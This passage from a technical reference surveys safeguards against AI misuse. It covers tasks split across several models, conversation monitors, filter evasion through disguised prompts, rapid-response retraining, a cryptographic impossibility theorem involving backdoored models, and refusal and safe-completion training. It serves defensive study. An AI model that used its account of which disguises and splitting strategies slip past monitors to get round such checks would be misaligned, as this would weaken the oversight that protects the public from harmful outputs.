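*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) extends the problem to several models. In its formal version, an attacker picks a model and a prompt at each turn, sees the answer, and wins if any answer has some malicious property. A developer who tests one model alone examines only the special case in which the attacker has a single model. On 300 tasks that called for code with a deliberate security flaw, one pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, though neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The gain was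 smaller for another of the weaker models, which succeeded 25% of the time alone and at most 31% in combination. GPT-4 judged the results and a language model wrote the tasks, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be explained by that alone.

#### Monitors that judge the whole sequence

The natural response is to judge more than one answer at a time, and Brown and colleagues compared this with judging each answer alone. On single requests, a standard guard model had an AUC of 0.71 for ordinary jailbreak attempts but only 0.60 for fragments of divided tasks. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

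The team then judged users instead of individual requests. Its monitor keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, however old they are, and a language model reads them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the model can connect the requests. Attackers who adapted to the monitor could still raise its false positive rate considerably. The method also assumes that the company can trace all of a person's requests to one account.

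Pramod and colleagues studied agents and measured both whether and when a monitor reacts. They define a divided task as a set of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, though none achieves it alone. Their "harm window" runs from the point where the agent first commits to something harmful to the point where it completes the goal. An alarm after the window is too late, and an alarm before it interrupts work that has done no harm yet. The results below are for one model at settings that raise false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

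| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged at some point | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations that another step extracts first | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

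Even the monitor that saw one message at a time did far better than the single-request detector that Brown and colleagues tested. This is probably because an agent eventually has to do something recognizably harmful, such as sending the fraudulent email or logging in with the stolen password, whereas requests for fragments can all look harmless. Developers of agents therefore have an easier version of this problem than developers of chatbots, whose users carry out the harmful step somewhere else.

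The last column is less encouraging. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. The team also made versions of the conversations in which the agent refuses at the point where the harm would have begun. On most of the models they tried, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. So the monitors are better at recognizing a dangerous subject than a dangerous act.

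The false alarm rate is also high for real traffic. Suppose 100 conversations in 100,000 are harmful. A monitor that catches 94 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will produce about 10,000 alarms, and fewer than one in 100 will be correct. Pramod and colleagues warn against taking the AUC figures as evidence that the monitors are ready to block real users. They add that scores on their benchmark don't measure how well a monitor handles attackers who are trying to evade it.

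Results for conversations with chatbots are mixed too. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites human testers who used several turns to get past defenses more than 70% of the time, though single-turn attacks on the same defenses succeeded less than 10% of the time. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that a moderator trained to read whole conversations reduced attackers' success rate by 51.2%. *BioShield* (2026) reports that a filter for biology questions, which judges each prompt in context, lowered the success rate to 22.7% in preliminary tests.

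Part of the difficulty is combining evidence across turns. If a monitor rates 19 turns at 1 out of 10 and one turn at 10, the average is 1.45, which hides the dangerous turn. Session length can also be a problem. *The Oversight Gap* found that two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop.

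None of these monitors handles the case Jones and colleagues describe. When the pieces go to models from different companies, each company may see only requests that are harmless by any reasonable definition, so one company can't close the gap by improving its own definition.

### The nearest result that is not banned

A cleaning robot rushes through its work and breaks a white vase. Its owners add a rule against breaking white vases, and the next day it breaks a blue one. They ban that too, and it breaks a red one. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The robot broke the first vase because hurrying served its goal. Behavior very similar to what the rules ban is likely to serve that goal almost as well, and may be just as harmful.

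In the early 1980s, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. It found a powerful and unwelcome use for a rule about swapping damaged warships with supply ships, and the organizers changed the rule. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one, damaged ships sank themselves so they wouldn't slow the rest of the fleet.

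The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests that the AI could treat the patches as examples and learn what they have in common, instead of obeying each one literally. After bans on breaking white, blue and red vases, it should conclude that it must not break any vase, and with enough varied examples it might infer bans that nobody wrote. Some generalization is unavoidable, since even a ban on breaking white vases has to apply in every room and every light. Armstrong leaves open whether the method would extend to most of the rules people care about, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate its owners instead.

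Modern classifiers learn in roughly this way, from many examples based on written rules. A robot that has really learned not to break things has no further reason to look for another vase, but the pressure on a classifier's bans usually comes from a person, who still wants the malware after the classifier has learned the general rule.

Wide generalization still helps because it makes the person search longer, but someone who can keep trying may eventually get through. Suppose a learned patch stops 99% of the variations on a banned request. Someone who tries 100 variations, each with an independent 1% chance of success, will get at least one through about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chances aren't actually independent, and a provider may close the account long before the hundredth attempt.

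The available measurements support this cautious view. After a report from Amazon led to Fable 5's temporary suspension, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure does not cover similar techniques. Brown and colleagues came closer to testing generalization by giving their trained detector new examples of the kinds of attacks it had trained on, and its AUC for divided tasks was only 0.76.

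A system can also generalize to the wrong rule. Armstrong's vases are an easy case because the rule the owners want, "don't break vases", is simpler than the rule they wrote. Anthropic's distinction between ordinary flaws and flaws that no other model can find is much more complicated than "block anything that sounds like hacking", so a classifier that learns from a few patches may well learn something closer to the simpler rule. The improved classifier did flag more harmless requests during routine coding, as one would expect if it had learned such a rule, though Anthropic doesn't give the cause.

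The reply therefore holds only in part when the pressure comes from a person. It matters more whether the nearest result that gets through is useful to that person. The safety margin helps here because the classifier also blocks harmless activities around a banned one, so someone who gets slightly past the boundary ends up in the margin. According to Anthropic, the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, had ended up there. The margin can't help in this way at the edge of the definition's scope. A phishing email that delivers malware is prohibited, but a scam without malware falls under another classifier or none, and a wider margin around the malware rule may not cover it.

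### Reviewing a definition for gaps

When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in the summer of 2026, it revised the wording, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training examples, retrained the classifier and tested it on harmful and harmless requests. All but the last of the steps below would fit into the revision and consultation stages, and the last step belongs with the testing.

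1. Take each loss from the earlier analysis, including losses to people outside the company, and find the rule that forbids it. For every excluded topic, write down which other safeguard covers it and confirm this with the people who run that safeguard.
2. For each rule, write the most ordinary honest request that it would block, and put it beside the harmful request it most resembles. If the two are the same, stop editing the rule and decide who should have access.
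3. Mark every phrase whose meaning depends on the outside world, such as "widely available". Record which tools the authors compared, and repeat the comparison on a fixed date or whenever a major new model appears.
4. Consider whether someone could divide the harm into harmless parts. Choose whether to judge answers, conversations or accounts, and note what a single company would never see.
5. At each boundary, name the nearest result that the rules allow. Ask a specialist whether a person who wanted the banned result would settle for it.
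6. Have several people who did not write the rules label the same borderline cases separately. Disagreement is normal: when Pramod and colleagues had different AI models mark where the harm began in 40 conversations, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. Rewrite the rules that produce the most disagreement.
7. After any patch, rerun the harmless requests as well as the harmful ones, and include neighbors of the case that prompted the patch.

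## Screening requests before the model answers

An input filter checks each request, then passes it on, blocks it or sends it to a weaker model. Filters take little compute, because a small model can do the checking, and they let the user watch the answer appear in real time. But they have to predict harm, because a written definition like Anthropic's describes harmful results and the filter has only a request that may lead to one.

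### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words or patterns, such as the names of nerve agents and the opening lines of famous jailbreaks. It is fast, and anyone can look up why it blocked a request. But it matches wording instead of meaning, so it blocks a history student's question about a nerve agent and misses a known jailbreak that has been slightly reworded.

A perplexity filter has no list. It uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Language models handle text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimate how likely each token is to come next. For a text of *N* tokens with estimated probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

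PPL = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If the model assigns every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had to pick from 20 equally likely tokens at each step. If each probability is 1/10,000, the perplexity is 10,000.

Some attack programs search automatically for strings of characters that make a model comply. The strings don't have to be readable, so they are usually gibberish with very high perplexity. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* that perplexity filters work against an attack of this type but not against one that produces fluent sentences. Fluent text has low perplexity whether or not the request is harmful. The filter can also flag unusual but harmless text, such as a list of serial numbers.

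A filter that measures fluency is a form of anomaly detection, because it compares a request with normal text and needs no examples of attacks. But its design still depends on knowledge of attacks, since designers chose to measure fluency because they knew of attacks that lacked it. Sekar and colleagues had noticed the same dependence in intrusion detectors two decades earlier.

The other two kinds of filter are classifiers that learn from examples. Jailbreak detectors, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, look for known tricks, while guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, look for harmful subjects. Developers use similar classifiers to look for injected instructions in the material an agent reads. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran both of Meta's filters on the same attacks in *GuardrailAgent*.

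| Requests | Flagged by Prompt Guard | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed scripts that people copy | 100% of both | 49% and 65% |
| Two attacks that obscure the wording | 0% of both | 100% and 97% |
| Varied jailbreaks from a public collection | 44% | 54% |
| Attacks that a program rewords individually | About a third | 49% to 67% |
| Harmless requests | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The Llama Guard figures include cases where it flagged the answer instead of the request, which gives it some advantage. Prompt Guard caught every copy of the two well-known scripts and none of the obscured requests, as one would expect of an adversary model. It is more surprising that Llama Guard, which is designed to recognize harm, missed a third to a half of the scripted attacks, since the scripts did not make the requests any less harmful.

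Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *AdaptiveGuard* using an older version of Llama Guard. They disguised each of 100 plainly worded harmful requests in three ways. The filter caught 72% of the plain requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of those in the three disguises. Since only the disguise differed between versions, it must account for the drop. The assumption in the invented example at the start of this reference, that an outcome checker does equally well whatever technique the attacker uses, is badly wrong for a filter that reads only requests.

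Some researchers try to detect disguise in general instead of particular disguises. Lin and colleagues reason that a successful jailbreak is fragile, since an attacker usually finds it only after many failures. They change the numerical form of a prompt slightly and check whether the model now refuses. In their first experiments, they could always find a change that made the model refuse a jailbreak, and never one that made it refuse a harmless prompt. *DoubtProbe* converts a request into a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline alone, and treats missing information as a sign of disguise. A direct check for harmful meaning is also necessary, because a plainly worded request for something dangerous has no disguise to find. Together, the two checks reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 29% to 10% and wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless requests.

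### Testing guard models on new prompts

Developers usually report how well a guard model does on public collections of harmful prompts, which may resemble the model's training data or even be part of it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models, most of them from large companies, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The new prompts mostly put requests into plausible settings, such as academic research or a company's security review.

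Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. (The paper's abstract and results give 33.8%, but two of its illustrations give 24%.) Young concludes that every model did substantially worse on new prompts, and that developers should judge guard models mainly by how small this drop is.

The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, which most of the models correctly allowed, but the models were supposed to refuse all but 10 of the 145 new prompts. A guard model that allowed everything would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, and would seem to generalize badly even though it had learned nothing. Young's published totals allow an estimate of the results for harmful prompts alone, assuming that each model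 treated the 10 harmless new prompts as it treated the other harmless ones.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

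Qwen3Guard's collapse is real by this measure, but most of Llama Guard's apparent drop comes from the mix of prompts. A small drop is a poor reason to choose a filter, because even a filter that guessed at random would show no drop. Granite Guardian, in the last row, dropped least, but it missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones.

The test also can't separate a failure to recognize harm from a disagreement about what counts as harm. One of the new prompts asks, "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" The models allowed most of the prompts in the same category, and Young counted nearly all of these decisions as misses. Another prompt is from a customer who wants a late refund because of a death in the family. Granting the refund might lose a shop money, but the request doesn't involve any of the crimes or other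 hazards that guard models are usually trained to detect. Some of the 57-point fall is therefore what this report calls a specification gap, or simply a difference between two definitions, but nobody can tell how much.

Young acknowledges other limits. Young wrote the new prompts and may have favored styles likely to succeed. The small sample gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and the results can't prove that any model had trained on the public prompts. But the test does show that a model can score high on the public prompts and very low on prompts that reflect someone else's idea of a harmful request.

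A better test of generalization keeps the definition the same and changes only the form, as Yang and colleagues did, or leaves out whole sources of data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, took the second approach, training classifiers on 17 of 18 datasets and testing them on the one left out. The usual method, which mixes all the datasets and sets aside a random part for testing, gave AUC scores 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. Fomin also found that a classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a filter can do well on the usual test partly by learning each dataset's quirks. These classifiers read a model's internal activity instead of the text, and the size of the effect may differ for ordinary guard models.

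In Young's experiment, two of the guard models also sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. One wrote the fake news article it was supposed to block. Guard models are usually chatbots that developers have retrained, and some prompts apparently bring back the old behavior.

### Responding quickly to each new attack

If filters will always miss some new attacks, a developer can try to limit how long each one works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as an alternative to building one filter that withstands every attack. It is the best case for modeling the adversary, because developers who use this approach expect their model of the adversary to be out of date and concentrate on updating it.

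The process starts when someone notices a successful jailbreak. A language model summarizes the jailbreak's strategy and writes many variants that use it to make other harmful requests. The developer retrains the filter on these variants together with harmless requests, then adjusts its threshold so that the filter refuses about as often as before.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six attack strategies against three chat models, each behind the filter Llama Guard 2. They gave the filter one example of each strategy and up to 1,000 generated variants.

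- For new attacks that used the same strategies, the success rate fell by 99.6%.
- For altered versions of the strategies, which the filter had not trained on, it fell by 93.6%.

Of the attacks that would have succeeded before the update, about 4 in 1,000 of the familiar type and 64 in 1,000 of the altered type still did. Most of the improvement came from the generated variants. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the team only repeated the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it used all the variants. A filter made of text patterns, the closest thing in the test to a word list, also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones.

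The altered attacks still used the six strategies, so the 93.6% result doesn't cover any others. The method makes small changes to an old attack less useful, so attackers have to find new strategies more often. When someone posts a new strategy online, a quick update can let the filter recognize it before most attackers have benefited from it.

#### What happened in production

The approach has since moved into a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the guard model of Sangfor, a Chinese security company. People first confirm a new threat and prepare examples, which takes about two hours. AI models then generate roughly 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the guard model. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15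 new threats. The exception involved a language that the AI models writing the training examples handled poorly.

Ming and colleagues give results for six of these threats. Three were new disguises for familiar harms, and three were harms the filter had never learned to recognize. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful requests a filter catches (*R*) and the share of its alarms that are correct (*P*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

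| Threat, in order of update | Original filter | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise A | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about national territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Disguise B | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Disguise C | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The last column shows that rapid response works on threats the filter has been updated to catch. The filter also did well on versions of the three disguises taken from academic papers, with final scores between 92 and 97, though it had not trained on them. The middle columns show that updates for earlier threats helped little with later ones. Five earlier updates raised the score on Disguise C by only about 11 points, and the update for Disguise C then raised it by another 28.

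Updating a filter can also reduce false positives. Before its update for Disguise B, a type of role-play, the filter blocked 67% of harmless requests in the same style. The system trains on harmful and harmless examples that share a style or subject, and after the update the rate fell to about 2%. This drop matters because, as *DoubtProbe* warns, broadening a filter to cover more attacks can make it refuse more harmless requests.

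#### Noticing that something is wrong

Rapid response can't begin until someone notices the attack. Yang and colleagues automated this step by measuring how far a prompt lies from the filter's training data and flagging outliers as possible new attacks. Their filter needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against an attack, but the slowest case took 38.

When Ming and colleagues ran Yang's filter on Sangfor's threats, its detector never flagged the two kinds of misinformation, because the requests used ordinary language. Sangfor's system therefore compares the meaning of each conversation with that of its ten nearest neighbors in the training data. It groups the conversations that are unusually far away and sends any group of 30 or more to human reviewers. This is one of the few automatic methods for finding specification gaps, but it can't determine whether an unfamiliar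 subject is harmful. Ming and colleagues report that customer complaints revealed most of the missing harms.

Chang and colleagues used a second check, on the model's answers, to improve their input filter. Whenever this check caught a harmful answer to a request the filter had let through, the system added that request to the filter's library. The filter started with an empty library and caught 3% of attacks, rising to 80% after about 90 attacks. It learned to catch attacks that follow a fixed script within a few examples, but did much worse on attacks that a program rewords each time.

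All of these systems need to recognize a harmful result to tell that an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can do this after the answer has gone out, and in their experiment another classifier did it. So even this approach to modeling the adversary depends on a slower outcome model. It would have the same specification gaps as that model, because an attack will never trigger an update if nobody recognizes its result as harmful.

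The delay also limits where the method is suitable. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great damage. A day's delay is probably acceptable for a scam that needs thousands of messages to make money, but not for the one missing step in making a biological weapon, because retraining the filter can't take back an answer the model has already given.

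### A theorem about fast filters

A filter is useful partly because it uses much less computing power than the model behind it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can make reliable filtering impossible.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The maker then publishes *n* and a starting number *r*, and the solution is

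*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

This is the remainder after squaring *r* a total of *t* times and dividing by *n*. Without the primes, the solver has to do the squarings one after another, as far as anyone knows. The maker can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, then *n* is 77. With *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. With large enough numbers, the solver may need hours to find what the maker can compute in a fraction of a second.

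In the theorem, the solution to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request, and the whole package looks like an innocent prompt. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read the request. A filter without enough time can't even tell that the prompt contains one. More exactly, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a model for which all of the following hold:

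- the model answers the attacker's prompts almost exactly as an ordinary model would answer the bare harmful requests
- it behaves normally on nearly all innocent prompts
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, except by a very small margin.

"Much faster" here means that if the puzzle takes about *t* steps, the filter's running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the filter can't examine the model's internals.

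A filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues reply that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. A company might run a slow filter only on the few requests that a fast one flags, but this wouldn't help against the attacker in the theorem, because the fast filter doesn't flag that attacker's prompts.

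Two related theorems drop the assumption of a gap in computing power and cover every filter that runs in a feasible amount of time. However, they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by holding the private key that matches a public one. They therefore describe a model with a back door better than an ordinary chatbot that someone has tricked.

The main theorem proves that a model with this weakness can exist, but it doesn't estimate how often filters fail on actual models. The model in the proof has a puzzle-solving routine built into it. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived, but point out that cryptographic flaws that once looked artificial later led to real thefts. Yang's results may reflect a milder version of the same gap, in which a large model can decode a disguise that a small filter can't, but they can be explained without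 cryptography.

The theorem also does not rule out checking the answer. The model responds as if it had received the bare request, so the harmful answer is readable and an ordinary output classifier could still recognize it. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about filters that read both the request and the answer, but it concerns answers whose harm is itself too hard to detect, and a working recipe for a nerve agent is not normally one of them.

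### Checking who is asking

Even a filter with unlimited computing power can't tell a security tester from a burglar who sends the same words. To distinguish them, the developer has to use information from outside the text, and the most obvious choice is an adversary model based on the user's identity.

Anthropic used request screening in June 2026 to release one underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with its classifiers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. For its models with strong cyber capabilities, OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

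Vetting lowers the share of requests that come from people who mean harm, which raises the damage needed to justify blocking everyone. If one request in 1,000 comes from a criminal, blocking is right only if the damage from answering a criminal is more than about 1,000 times the benefit of answering an honest user. Suppose vetting admits 90% of honest applicants and 1% of criminals. Only about one request in 90,000 from vetted users then comes from a criminal, so the damage would have to be about 90 times as large to justify blocking the same requests.

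How a criminal phrases the request also doesn't affect the vetting, so a novel jailbreak doesn't directly help them pass it. They have to deceive the people who run the program or take over an account those people have already approved.

Stolen accounts could undo much of the benefit of vetting. If thieves send one in every 5,000 requests from vetted accounts, the share of malicious requests rises to about one in 4,700, and nearly all of those come from thieves. Better background checks wouldn't help, because the original owners were honest. The developer would need strong login security and a way to notice when an account starts to behave differently, which brings back the problems of anomaly detection. A vetted account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, because it gives access to a model with fewer safeguards.

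Vetting also excludes honest people. In the invented numbers, 10% of honest applicants fail, and many others would never apply. A large infrastructure company can easily show what it does, but a student, a volunteer who maintains free software or the only IT worker at a small hospital may find that harder. A list of trusted users resembles a specification of permitted behavior because anyone not on it has no access by default. OpenAI's practice of refusing more requests from high-risk accounts has the opposite weakness, because a criminal with no record starts with normal access.

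At the release, Anthropic was working on a more standardized program for vetted users, but Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios it had no clear timeline. Until that program opened, legitimate users outside the small group could use only Fable 5, with its wide safety margin.

Knowing who someone is also doesn't establish what they have permission to do. A security tester may have a contract to break into one company's network, then use the same account to attack another's. A developer could ask for proof of authorization for each target, but checking it would be slow, and the model would still have to stay within the agreed limits. If a vetted user's agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, the resulting commands come from an approved account even though the user never asked for them.

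## Training the model to refuse, to limit its answers or to lack the knowledge

The model may well be able to answer a request that gets past the filters, so developers also build safeguards into the model itself. They can train it to refuse some requests, or to answer but leave out the dangerous detail. They can also keep dangerous material out of its training data so that it lacks that knowledge.

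These methods differ in what the model has to recognize. To refuse correctly, it usually has to judge the user's intent, which requires an adversary model. To limit an answer, it has to recognize when what it is about to write would have a harmful result. A model that lacks the knowledge doesn't have to recognize anything, because its developer has already applied an outcome model to the training data.

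### Refusing by reading intent

In refusal training, developers give a model many sample requests with the right response to each, either a full answer or a short, apologetic refusal. The model learns from these examples which new requests to answer and which to refuse. But honest and malicious people often want the same information, so the right response often depends on what the user seems to intend.

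*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how this affected o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about setting off a fireworks charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge. It would therefore have refused a display technician who used the blunter wording, but given all the details to a bomb maker who used the technical wording.

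Refusal training works well on openly malicious requests. It is weak against disguised ones because, according to Yuan and colleagues, it emphasizes when to refuse over what makes an answer unsafe. A jailbreak only has to change how the request looks, and each new disguise is a novel attack.

A model that can only answer fully or refuse handles dual-use subjects badly, even when users don't disguise their requests. The people who write its policy must either block a subject such as virology or accept that some answers will contain dangerous detail, because they can't tell the model to explain the general principle and omit the procedure.

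### Rewarding the content of the answer

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5. The method adds that missing option and grades the model on what it writes.

#### The supervised stage

Every training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behavior, with a written specification of what makes an answer unsafe. The developers put the specification in front of the request, and a reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the specification, discards any unsafe examples. The developers then train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer without the specification in the prompt, so it has to learn the rules.

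OpenAI had already used this procedure, which it calls deliberative alignment, to train o1 and o3 to either comply or refuse. With safe-completions, the model can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse, giving a reason and suggesting alternatives.

#### The reinforcement stage

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Two scoring models grade each answer from 0 to 1. One score, *s*, measures how well the answer complies with the specification, and serious violations get 0. The other, *h*, measures helpfulness. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product

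*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores for the fireworks question show the effect.

| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *h* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and a list of manuals to consult | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The same guidance with some restricted detail | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

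If the reward were the average of the two scores, the full instructions and the bare refusal would receive nearly the same reward, 0.50 and 0.55. Multiplying the scores instead brings both rewards close to zero, so the model learns to look for answers that are both safe and useful.

The last row shows a weakness. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as maximizing helpfulness within safety constraints, but multiplying the two scores lets the model trade one for the other. An answer with a safety score of 0.8 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe one if it is more than 1.25 times as helpful. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much the scoring model lowers the safety score for small violations.

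A gap in the specification has a worse effect. If the specification omits a harm, every answer that causes it gets a safety score of 1, so the reward equals *h*. Training then pushes the model toward the most detailed answer it can give.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior for this method. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The model may therefore describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but can't give a working procedure. Intent still matters in one case. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give anyone else.

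#### The results by type of prompt

Yuan and colleagues first compared two models resembling OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, then compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and each model answered every prompt four times. Another model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, graded the answers for safety, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

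| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled experiment | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled experiment | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

The controlled experiment is better evidence for the method than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models also differ in design, training data and general ability. In the experiment, safety improved on dual-use prompts, as the theory predicts, but fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. GPT-5's largest lead over o3, however, was on malicious prompts, so part of that lead probably comes from something other than safe-completions. Yuan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that stronger models learn the method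 more effectively.

The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A model could lower this share just by adding trivial failures, but the team also found a shift toward less severe harm when it counted all answers to the main set of prompts, both safe and unsafe.

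The automatic safety grader applied OpenAI's own policy, which might favor a model trained on that policy. The team therefore asked people who were not shown the policy to judge answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model's gain in helpfulness over the refusal model was much clearer than its gain in safety. The raters judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model more helpful 30% of the time.

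These prompts came from ordinary use, so the results don't show how the method handles an adaptive attack. The scoring models also don't run in the deployed product, so the trained model has to recognize by itself that its answer is becoming dangerous, and a request disguised in a new way might still mislead it.

According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company used the method in both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5. Refusals remain the first safeguard on its later Astra model and still depend partly on who is asking.

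### Drafting an answer and then judging it

A jailbreak can hide what a user wants, but a useful answer usually reveals it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to check its intended answer before responding, a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model writes a one-to-five-sentence summary of the answer it would give, then compares the summary with its safety policies. If the summary passes, the model writes the full answer. Otherwise it refuses, and the user never sees the summary.

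The team built about 80,000 training examples, including harmful requests, harmless requests, and versions of both that looked like jailbreaks. It trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, either on these examples or by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average share of harmful requests, both undisguised and under seven kinds of attack, that each model handled safely. It also gives the share of harmless jailbreak-style requests that each model answered.

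| Version | Llama, harmful requests handled safely | Llama, harmless jailbreak-style requests answered | Qwen, harmful requests handled safely | Qwen, harmless jailbreak-style requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 99% | 31% | 99% |
| Trained on examples | 90% | 99% | 90% | 98% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% | 98% | 89% |

Training on examples made the models much safer while adding almost no false positives. The most effective attack that adapted to the model's responses still succeeded about 30% of the time against the Llama version. Reinforcement learning reduced that rate to about 3%.

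The reward in reinforcement training counted the safety of the draft as well as the final answer, so the model learned to write safe drafts. That keeps harmful text out of the model's reasoning, but it also removes the evidence the check was supposed to examine. To write a safe draft, the model must have recognized the harm while reading the request, as a refusal-trained model does, and this rather than the check may explain the reinforcement results. The Qwen version also seems to have learned partly to recognize disguises, since it refused 11% of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, compared with about 1% for the original. On two other tests of unnecessary refusals, though, both reinforcement-trained models did better than the originals.

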